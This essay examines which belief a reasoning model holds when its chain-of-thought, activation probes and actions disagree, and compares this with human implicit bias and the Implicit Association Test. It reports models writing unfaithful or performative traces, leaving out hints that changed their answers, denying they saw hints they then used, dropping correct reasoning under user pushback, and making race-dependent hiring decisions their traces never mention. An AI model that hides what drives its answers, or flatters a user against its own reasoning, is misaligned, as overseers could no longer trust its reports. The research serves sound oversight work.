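# Which belief a language model holds when its reasoning trace and internal representations disagree

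## What a trace, an activation and an action can each show about belief

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. People read traces to learn what a model takes to be true and how it reached its answer. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, and watch what the model does afterwards. When these sources of evidence disagree, it is unclear which of them, if any, shows what the model believes.

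Suppose an engineer gives a reasoning model the measurements from a road bridge and asks whether the bridge passes its load test. In its trace, the model works through the figures and concludes that the bridge passes. A probe, a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from the network's activations, assigns a probability of 0.9 to "fails". Later the engineer asks the model to plan the week's traffic, and it routes the lorries away from the bridge. Does the model believe that the bridge passes?

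### How a model writes its trace and its answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a chain of computations called layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model makes "Louisiana" likely and "banana" very unlikely. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

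The model uses this loop to write the trace, then a marker that ends it, then the final answer. Every token of the trace becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. But attention draws on the internal lists at earlier tokens as well as the words, so a good deal of information can pass forward without appearing as text.

Activations are the internal numbers that the network computes afresh for each text, whereas the weights, the parameters set by training, stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, connect this to an old distinction in philosophy between standing and occurrent beliefs. A person asleep can still hold the standing belief that plaid ties are hideous, and the belief becomes occurrent when they think about it. They propose that a model's standing representations are in its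 weights and its occurrent ones are in its activations.

### Probes and forced answering

The simplest probe is linear. For the bridge it would compute

p(fails | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token in one layer, and w is a list of the same length that contains the probe's weight for each activation. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that total. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. As a simplified example, suppose h contained only two activations, with h = (1.5, −0.4), w = (1.2, −0.5) and b = 0.2. The total is 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2, and σ(2.2) is about 0.9.

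To find w and b, a researcher records the activations for many texts, labels each text, and adjusts the probe until its outputs fit the labels. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used this formula with the label "this trace reached a wrong answer", trained the probe on 100 mathematics problems, and kept whichever layer predicted best. The bridge probe would need its own labelled examples, such as descriptions of structures that had passed or failed. The 0.9 therefore depends on which label the researcher chose, and what such a classifier detects is itself disputed.

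A probe can also miss information because it reads the wrong tokens. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose, using activations from points along its reasoning trace. A linear probe reading single tokens was 31.85% accurate, not much better than guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token of the trace so far, was 87.98% accurate. A linear probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack it.

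Forced answering needs no trained classifier. The researcher cuts the trace short, adds the marker that closes the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model produce the next token. Boppana and colleagues end the added text where a letter from A to D must come next. They exponentiate the model's raw scores for the four letters and divide each result by the sum of all four, which gives four probabilities. In the bridge example, a researcher could cut the trace after its third line, add "The bridge", and compare the probabilities of "passes" and "fails".

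This method has the advantage that the model itself produces the answer, but a trace cut off in the middle is unlike anything the model writes on its own. In the smaller models that the researchers tested, forced answers predicted the eventual choice less accurately than the probe did, and they suspect the abrupt cut is partly why.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Discussions of it often conflate three situations that have quite different implications for what the model believes. We can call them the silent trace, the contradicted trace and the overruled trace.

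A silent trace has not yet stated a conclusion, or reads as undecided, although a probe or forced answering can already recover the answer. Boppana and colleagues give the example of a question about the meaning of "New World Order". Their probe put over 90% on one option before the trace began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. They call this performative reasoning, and it seems to be common. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, could decode the final answer before the first word of the trace on most of their tasks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that steps written after the answer has settled are the most frequent type of mismatch.

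Still, a trace that doesn't mention a belief doesn't contradict a probe that detects it. If the bridge model wrote "let me check the girders" while the probe already read 0.9 for "passes", and then concluded "passes", the main open question would be when it had decided.

A contradicted trace is a harder case, because the text asserts one thing while the activations, at the same moment, point to the opposite. The nearest published example comes from Yuan and colleagues. They asked models how confident they were in their own mathematical reasoning, on a scale of 1 to 5. Wrong traces averaged 4.55 and correct ones 4.87, so the stated confidence hardly separated them. The probe separated them much better, and in 65% of the wrong traces high stated confidence went with a probe score above one half for "error". A classifier that saw only the words of the first step did far worse than a probe reading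 the activations at that step. (On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting, the scores were 0.59 and 0.79.)

These cases fall short of the bridge in one respect. The probe in that study signals that the answer is probably wrong but doesn't indicate any other answer, and a model could carry such a signal without representing the right answer. The signal also varies in strength. To check that the probe was not just detecting hard problems, the researchers compared correct and wrong traces on the same problem. In one of the four models, the average scores were nearly the same, 0.454 for correct traces and 0.502 for wrong ones.

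A trace is overruled when the model's final answer or a later action goes against the conclusion of the written reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked the reasoning model Qwen3-32B where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. When the user replied "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again in a trace that ended with the correct answer, C, but its final answer was D.

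To measure how often this happens, they asked the model each question and then pushed back eight times without offering new evidence. They then looked at the questions the model answered correctly at first and later got wrong. On two multiple-choice tests, the trace was still right in about half of these cases when the model first gave a wrong answer. With reasoning switched off, leaving only the text of the reply to inspect, the figure fell to between 12% and 15%. A second model checked 100 of these overruled traces and found the same conclusion in 86 and no clear conclusion in 13, so some are less clear than the tonsil example.

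A model's final answer can contradict its trace even without pressure from a user. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes 31 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, wrote every step of a long chain of logical operations correctly and then gave the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues examined the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible letters immediately after the trace. In 84% of the overruled cases, the correct letter was still the most likely one, so the internal reading agreed with the trace and the answer disagreed with both. This suggests that an overruled trace is not just a contradicted trace whose hidden content has appeared in the answer. In the bridge case, the activations and the traffic plan both disagree with the trace, so an argument that works for one case may not work for the other.

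### The moment of measurement

A model can change its mind within a single trace, as a person can from one day to the next. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a short program prints in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the option that would be right under Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rose to 90% as the trace went through the choices. At step 38 the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction and the written conclusion then shifted together. Anyone who compared the probe's prediction from just before that step with the final answer would mistake this change for a conflict.

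The same model can also reach different conclusions about the same case when it reasons more than once. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a single case, for instance whether a given player in the deception game Werewolf was the werewolf. They sampled several stretches of reasoning and asked repeatedly for a probability at the end of each. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which stretch of reasoning the model had produced. A reading taken before the trace may therefore concern a different state from a reading taken after it.

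The meaning of a reading from a model's activations can become uncertain over a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave a model a scripted conversation in which it made extravagant claims about the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, the classifier scored the false answers on that topic as more factual than the true ones, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model may have changed its view, or it may have been playing a part set up by the conversation, an explanation the researchers find consistent with their results. The classifier may also have stopped measuring what it measured at the start.

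In the bridge case, suppose that the 0.9 comes from the last token of the trace, just after the model has written that the bridge passes, and that the traffic request follows in the same conversation with no new information about the bridge in between. In a new conversation, the trace would not be part of the input, and the verdict and the traffic plan would have only the model's weights in common.

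### What the theories of belief count as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief, in the standard philosophical sense, as roughly the attitude of taking something to be the case. A person can believe something without reflecting on it, and most of what they believe is not on their mind at any given time. Philosophers disagree about what having this attitude consists in, and each main theory draws attention to a different part of the bridge case.

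Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role, meaning that the thinker can use it to reason and decide what to do. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, illustrates this with someone who wants a beer, retrieves the stored representation that there is beer in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. The theory favours activations as evidence of belief, but a probe reading can show only that a model has a representation, not what role it plays.

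Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and reason as though it were true. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge, for example, says so if asked, goes to the fridge when they want one, and is surprised to find it empty. For a dispositionalist, this pattern is the belief, whatever mechanism produces it. On this view, the main evidence for what a model believes is its behaviour across many situations, and its reasoning trace is one part of that behaviour.

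Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. It also favours behaviour as evidence, but an observer has to explain all of the behaviour together, so a single diverted lorry is weak evidence. Smolin and Wilder based a test on this idea. They gave a model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each case, then checked whether one number, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict the responses they had held back. The number predicted those responses well for the most capable models.

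On both behavioural views, inferring a belief from an action requires assumptions about what the agent wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. A planner who was sure that the bridge passes might still divert lorries to spare the road surface.

None of these theories gives the trace special weight. The view Schwitzgebel calls intellectualism comes closest, since it holds that sincere assertion is enough, or nearly enough, for belief. It would favor the trace only if writing one counts as sincere assertion.

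All of this assumes that "belief" applies to language models, which is not settled. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models represent the world, but leave open whether model behaviour is stable enough from prompt to prompt to count as the product of beliefs and desires. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that perhaps no representation in a model meets their conditions for belief, and think that talk of belief would then probably not be very useful. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still refuse to use the word "belief". The question about the bridge is therefore which of the model's states is its belief about the load test, if it has one.

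## Implicit bias in people and in language models

Philosophers debated divided belief in people well before reasoning models existed. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equal intelligence convincing, and argues for it sincerely and often. Yet on the first day of term, some students look brighter to her than others, and the black students are never among them. An insightful comment from a black student surprises her more than one from a white student would. The bias affects her grading and the way she runs discussions, and when she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is clever. Juliet may know all this about herself and try to correct it, so she need not be lying or deceiving herself.

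Juliet's sincere statements express a judgment, which in this literature means a conscious endorsement of a proposition at a particular moment. Schwitzgebel distinguishes five answers to the question of whether she also believes that the races are equally intelligent. The other philosophers in the table wrote about different cases, and he extends their views to Juliet.

| Verdict | What Juliet believes | Holder |
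|---|---|---|
| Pro-judgment | That the races are equally intelligent, as she judges | Aaron Zimmerman |
| Anti-judgment | That they are not equally intelligent | David Hunter |
| Shifting | Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Darrell Rowbottom |
| Contradictory belief | Both at once | Brie Gertler |
| In-between | It is not quite right to say that she believes in equality, or that she doesn't | Eric Schwitzgebel |

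Schwitzgebel can stipulate how Juliet reacts because she is fictional, but psychologists have to measure how real people react. Since 1998, their most popular tool for this has been the Implicit Association Test.

### How the Implicit Association Test works

The test measures how quickly people sort things into categories, and participants never give an opinion about anyone. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes the race version, in which faces and words appear on a screen and the participant sorts each one as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. For many trials, white faces and pleasant words share one key while black faces and unpleasant words share the other. Then the pairings switch, so that black faces share a key with pleasant words. Most people are faster with the first arrangement, and the score reflects the difference. For example,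 someone who averages 700 milliseconds with the first arrangement and 850 with the second has a gap of 150 milliseconds.

Psychologists traditionally thought the gap revealed unconscious personal attitudes that people could not or would not express. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a rival view, which has gained support over the past decade, that people automatically learn which things they see and hear together, and the test measures those associations whether or not the person endorses them. Simple computer models that learn word meanings only from which words appear near each other show similar associations. A person could therefore get a biased score partly because of what they have read, even if they drew no conclusion from it.

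Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, note that the ability to switch between tasks and to hold back an impulse can also affect scores on implicit measures. They also cite an experiment in which the presence of a black experimenter changed people's scores but not their stated attitudes.

It is also unclear whether the test detects anything like a belief. Yumusak, in *Implicit Bias and the Unconscious*, reviews mixed evidence. In one experiment, students read arguments for employing more black professors. Strong arguments lowered their bias scores more than weak ones did, but only among students who had been given a reason to think the matter through, which suggests some sensitivity to reasons. In another, participants learned to associate one of two invented groups, the Niffites and the Luupites, with bad traits. The researchers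 then told some participants that the groups had been mixed up, and told others a story in which the bad group turned out to be the good one. Participants reversed their stated opinions, but the bias in their test scores only weakened after the mix-up explanation and did not weaken after the story. Madva (2016), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, argues that beliefs must respond properly to logical words such as "not" and that implicit attitudes don't, though he regards the evidence as inconclusive.

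### What the scores predict

A test of a lasting attitude should give a similar result when the same person takes it again. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and critic of the test, collected the evidence in *defund implicit bias research* (2020). The correlation between two attempts was about 0.4 when they were a few hours apart, and between 0.22 and 0.30 when they were a few days apart, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Studies lasting several years suggest that the consistent part of the score is very stable, so the test may measure something lasting. But a single score is a poor measure of a particular person's attitude.

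Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, examined how well the scores predict behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) combined 122 research reports on many topics and found that test scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgments and physiological reactions. Self-reports had a higher average correlation overall, at 0.361. For relations between black and white people, the test had the higher correlation, at 0.236 compared with 0.117 for self-reports.

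Later estimates of the correlation were lower. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination*, found 0.148, and Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019) found 0.097 for behaviour between social groups. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. For race, the estimated share fell from about 6% in 2009 to 2% in 2013, and the 2019 estimate for social groups in general was about 1%.

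Even a strong correlation would not show that the measured state causes the behaviour. Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, in which researchers tried to change scores on the Implicit Association Test and similar measures. If the scores reflect a state that drives behaviour, changing that state should change both. Many procedures did shift the scores a little, but they generally produced trivial changes in behaviour. In the 63 samples with enough data to check, changes in the scores did not account for changes in behaviour. Procedures that made people feel threatened had a small-to-moderate effect on behaviour (0.39 standard deviations) but almost none on the scores (0.05).

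Most of these studies used a single short session, and Forscher and colleagues caution that noisy measurement could have hidden a causal link. A procedure might also change how someone performs on the test without changing the underlying attitude. Still, the results undermine the inference that, because people find it hard to control their response times, the test reveals what they really think. A measure that bypasses what people say about themselves can pick up something other than a deeper belief, such as a familiar association or difficulty in switching tasks.

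Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) make one of the two main replies in defense of the test. They argue that a weak tendency can do substantial harm if it affects many people, or affects the same person repeatedly. Oswald and colleagues answered in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that the scores are still not good predictors of discrimination. Both points can be true, because a measure can be useful for studying a population but nearly useless for judging one member of it. To find out what Juliet believes, we would need a measure that is accurate for individuals.

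The other reply bears more directly on belief. Kurdi and colleagues point out that earlier studies regularly ignored measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the conduct measure)

If the test's reliability is 0.25, roughly the figure for retests a few days apart, and conduct is measured perfectly, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.097 to about 0.19, which is still modest. The test's defenders rightly point out that self-reports about race predicted conduct even less well than the test did, so the test's weakness is not a reason to trust self-reports instead.

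### Word associations and decisions in models

Language models can show a similar gap between what they state and how they choose. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models that predate the spread of reasoning models. GPT-4, for instance, overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as that women are bad at managing people. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time on ambiguous questions designed to elicit stereotypes.

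To test it indirectly, the researchers gave it a shuffled list of school subjects and asked it to write "girl" or "boy" after each. They scored the result as

bias = N(girl, arts) / N(girl) + N(boy, science) / N(boy) − 1

N(girl) is the number of subjects the model labelled "girl", and N(girl, arts) is how many of those were arts subjects. The terms for "boy" work the same way. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every choice fitted the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 used each label seven times and followed the stereotype five of those times for each label, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. With a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, the researchers found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

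The researchers then tested the models' decisions for bias. For example, a model might write short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and recommend who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It was also more likely to recommend a black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's. GPT-4 showed less bias when asked about one person at a time instead of comparing two.

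To connect the two tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both within the same prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This result is hard to interpret, although it looks much better than what the human test has achieved. The word pairings GPT-4 had just written were part of its input when it made the decision, so they may have influenced the decision directly.

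The researchers also computed a bias score from the embeddings of the words. This score correlated only moderately with the word pairings (0.36). It was closer than the pairings to a measure of internal representations, but it predicted GPT-4's decisions less well. However, the researchers could not access GPT-4's own embeddings, so they used embeddings from other OpenAI models.

Bai and colleagues warn against equating their test with the human one. People taking the human test reveal an association through small delays, while a model writes its pairings out in full. In that respect, their test is more like asking Juliet to match adjectives to groups on paper, though she would probably see its purpose and refuse to follow the stereotype. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to review its own answers, it largely failed to detect the bias.

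### Association tests on reasoning models

Lee and Lai looked for a closer counterpart to response time. They told five reasoning models to follow a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career", and then asked them to categorize a name such as Steve. In other trials, the rule paired men with family instead. The researchers counted the tokens in each trace, assuming that a longer trace means more effort. OpenAI's o3-mini used about 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. Three of the other models also tended to use more tokens in that condition, though the size of the effect varied.

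Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on all six tests involving race or gender, writing more when the rule matched the stereotype. On flowers and insects, it behaved like the others. Its traces often discussed whether the task was about bias, and about 16% mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name. Lee and Lai suspect that safety training explains the reversal. But recognising the test doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way, because Claude named the test more often when the rule went against the stereotype, and on race and gender it wrote less in that condition.

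A long reasoning trace, like a person's slow response, can have many causes. If token counts directly measured belief, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would hold the opposite stereotypes from o3-mini. Some difference in how their developers trained them seems a much more likely explanation for their different token counts.

Apsel and Jones reused the word-pairing test to see whether a model's results change when it writes a reasoning trace. They used the 15 stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias and ran each test 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without.

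| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. For Claude, the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

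Apsel and Jones tested whether deliberation overrides automatic associations in general by using words with no social content. "Cause" tends to appear near words for bad things and "restore" near words for good things, although people and models both rate such words as neutral when asked. The models still linked them with bad and good words, and reasoning did not significantly change this in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values emphasised in training, and that developers had not trained models to treat words like "cause" neutrally. It is still unclear whether the trace shapes a model's choice from the start or suppresses a biased answer that the model would otherwise give. Only suppression would mean that a conflict was still present inside the model.

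### Hiring decisions and silent traces

The closest parallel to Juliet's hiring committee is an experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers gave models real résumés from the IT sector, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against discrimination. The models showed almost no bias in simple versions of the task. When the researchers added details such as a description of the company's culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups.

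The bias favoured black and female candidates, the opposite of Juliet's bias and of what Bai and colleagues found when GPT-4 matched candidates to jobs. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the task, so it is hard to attribute a single belief about race to language models in general.

Karvonen and Marks then examined the reasoning traces the models wrote before deciding. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for black and female candidates. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when only the demographic signals changed, and none of the traces for those résumés mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumés were otherwise identical. Both traces noted long experience, a military background and a poorly presented résumé, but the model judged that the experience outweighed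 the concerns for Williams and not for Baker.

These are silent traces. Claude never saw the two candidates together, so it did not write that they were equally good or that race was irrelevant. Neither trace contradicts the decision in its run, and someone who read only Baker's would find an ordinary rejection. We can see the bias only by comparing the runs. Juliet, by contrast, openly asserts something that her conduct seems to contradict.

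The researchers also tried to remove the bias by editing activations. At each layer, they found a direction that separated prompts about, say, black and white people, and applied

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations at one token, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), and v · u measures how far the activations lie along u. The midpoint between the two groups' averages is b. The edit sets every candidate's value along u to b and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers edited race and gender together, and the remaining bias was typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically black college, although they had derived the directions from a separate set of artificial examples.

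This is good evidence that information about race inside these models affected their decisions, but weaker evidence about what the models believed. A model's decision could depend on a candidate's race without the model representing any claim about which candidates are more able, just as a recruiter might favour a group for reasons unrelated to ability. Karvonen and Marks also examined the written reasoning of commercial models, whose activations they could not access, but edited the activations of four open models. They therefore did not show that any one model both left race out of its reasoning and made different decisions when its activations were edited.

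### Where the comparison with people breaks down

In the obvious analogy with Juliet's case, the trace corresponds to her sincere statements, the probe to the Implicit Association Test, and the model's final answers and actions to her grading and hiring. The analogy is useful for identifying ways a probe could mislead. In the bridge example, a probe for "fails" might respond to words like "rust" and "crack" because they often accompany failure, much as the human test may respond to associations that a person has absorbed but doesn't accept.

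But Juliet's statements and her grading mostly happen on separate occasions. She may remind herself of her principles before marking an essay, whereas a model's trace always comes before its answer and can change the decision as well as report it. In one of Karvonen and Marks's scenarios, three commercial models showed a racial bias of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable bias when they reasoned first. The bias returned when the researchers told the models to be highly selective. So when a trace and an action agree, the trace may have caused the action, and we can't assume that both express a belief the model already had. An action that contradicts the trace is more surprising than Juliet's lapses, because the trace's conclusion was in the model's context when it acted.

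A probe also differs from the Implicit Association Test in how it is built. Researchers train a probe to match labels they have chosen, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Psychologists choose the categories and words for the human test, but they don't adjust its scoring until it picks out people already known to be racist. The main reliability concern is different too. A person's score can change from one sitting to the next, but the same probe always gives the same reading for the same activations. The main concern with a probe is that training it on other examples would change its reading.

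Researchers can intervene more directly on models than on people. The human test records only behaviour, in the form of key presses, and the procedures that Forscher and colleagues reviewed could act on people's attitudes only from outside. With access to a model's activations, a researcher can alter a chosen part of its internal state while it makes a decision and see whether the decision changes. When Karvonen and Marks did this, the bias nearly disappeared, whereas changing people's scores on implicit tests has so far done little to change their behaviour.

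## The case for the reasoning trace

Intellectualism offers the most direct philosophical support for the trace. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* defines it as the view that only the states behind what people say and consciously judge are beliefs. When someone's words and conduct conflict, an intellectualist takes the person to believe what they say and explains the conduct in some other way. Applied to a reasoning model, the view implies that the model believes what it concludes in its trace.

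On Aaron Zimmerman's 2007 pro-judgment view, as Schwitzgebel presents it, belief is what governs a person's thoughtful responses, the ones that evidence and argument can change. Zimmerman supports this by pointing to how we criticise people. He imagines someone who absent-mindedly carries rubbish to the place where the bin used to be. It would be odd to call this person ignorant, or to try to prove to them that the bin has moved, because they already know and only need a reminder.

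We can treat a reasoning model in much the same way. An engineer who disagrees with the verdict on the bridge can find the line in the trace with the wrong span and ask the model to redo the calculation. She can't do this with a probe reading of 0.9, because it comes with no reasons to dispute.

Schwitzgebel doubts that our criticism is so one-sided. His example is Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month and realises he needs another route, but drives towards the closed bridge the next morning. Nobody would call Ben uninformed, but we might well criticise him for stupidly thinking the bridge was still open, and remind him of the evidence he was neglecting. If so, the way we criticise people supports treating Ben's considered judgment as a belief, but it doesn't rule out that the state guiding his driving was also a belief.

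Another argument for intellectualism concerns inference. Marley-Payne traces it to Stephen Stich, who pointed out in 1978 that people can use a rule of grammar to understand sentences without being able to state the rule. Suppose a linguist's brain uses such a rule, and she also believes that if the rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. She still can't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the rule isn't available to her reasoning. If she could state the rule, she would draw the conclusion. Stich thought that beliefs are the states that can combine with one another to produce conclusions.

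Marley-Payne replies that even the beliefs we can state combine imperfectly. Many people can't think of a four-letter word ending in "eny", although they can spell "deny" when asked. And some states that we can't put into words combine very well. Roger Federer won a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final by using what he knew about Nadal's speed and position, and he did it too fast for conscious deliberation. Stich's test therefore makes belief a matter of degree. But a conclusion written in a trace meets the test well, because the model can use it at every later step of its reasoning.

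Intellectualists also disagree about which verbal states count as beliefs. Some require conscious judgment, so on their view a trace expresses a belief only if the model is conscious. Others require reflective endorsement, an assertion that someone reaches by deliberating and can support with reasons. A trace fits this second view much better, if the written deliberation actually leads to the conclusion.

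### Why a hard problem may have no answer before the trace

The way language models compute gives a reason to think the reasoning trace often reflects what they believe. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the trace to the notes people make when working through a hard maths problem. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next.

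The number of layers in a language model limits how many dependent steps it can compute before it writes a token. When the model processes a token, information moves only from the first layer to the last. Attention lets later tokens use earlier results, but a result computed at layer 40 is available to them only above layer 40. A longer prompt therefore gives the model more to combine but doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. Information from the last layer can return to the first only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the next input.

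If a network has L layers, the longest chain of layer computations behind an immediate answer is therefore L. After a trace of T tokens, it is

(T + 1) × L

If we assume for simplicity that each layer can do one step of a calculation, a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 successive steps before it starts to write, and a 500-token trace raises that limit to 50,100. If checking the bridge takes 300 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, the model can't have the answer in its activations when it starts to write. It has to write down partial results and reach the conclusion along the way. Consistent with this, Boppana and colleagues could decode answers early on easy questions but only later on hard ones.

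On such a problem, the trace is part of the process that forms the belief, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a report, accurate or not, of a belief the model already had. This is the strongest argument for the trace, and it doesn't depend on intellectualism. A representationalist could accept it too, because the written conclusion is a representation the model goes on to use.

The argument shows that some tokens must carry the intermediate results, but not that those tokens mean what an English reader takes them to mean. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several experiments that cast doubt on the second claim. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones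 without hurting performance on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open models' traces had little effect on their answers to maths questions.

The dots weaken the argument less than they seem to, because a dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Kambhampati's result is more serious, because it suggests that a model can benefit from a trace whose content is irrelevant to the problem. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that findings on smaller open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones. Even so, the argument from layers shows only that a long calculation has to pass through the text, not that the text means what it appears to mean, which requires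 separate evidence.

### Traces that leave out what moved the answer

The main objection to trusting traces is that they often leave out what influenced the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early evidence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

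In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues forced a model to answer after each sentence of its trace to see whether the answer still changed. If it had stopped changing, they inferred that the rest of the reasoning was post-hoc, written after the model had settled on its conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that one of their best-known findings, that faithfulness rises with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then falls, came from a single family of models. These experiments predate reasoning models, which developers train specifically to write long traces.

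In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two early reasoning models by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the metadata and information about how a grader would mark the question. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

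Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rate of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A simple keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces, compared with 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user.

These rates depend considerably on the classification method. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance (κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

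An omission also doesn't always mean that the trace is misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that the more traces researchers sampled for the same question, the more often they found one that mentioned the hint. The rate rose steeply for hints attributed to a professor but barely rose for hints in the metadata. The paper concludes that the hint probably shapes the reasoning even in runs where the model doesn't mention it, which would make many traces incomplete rather than false. But some traces are false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint and then used it.

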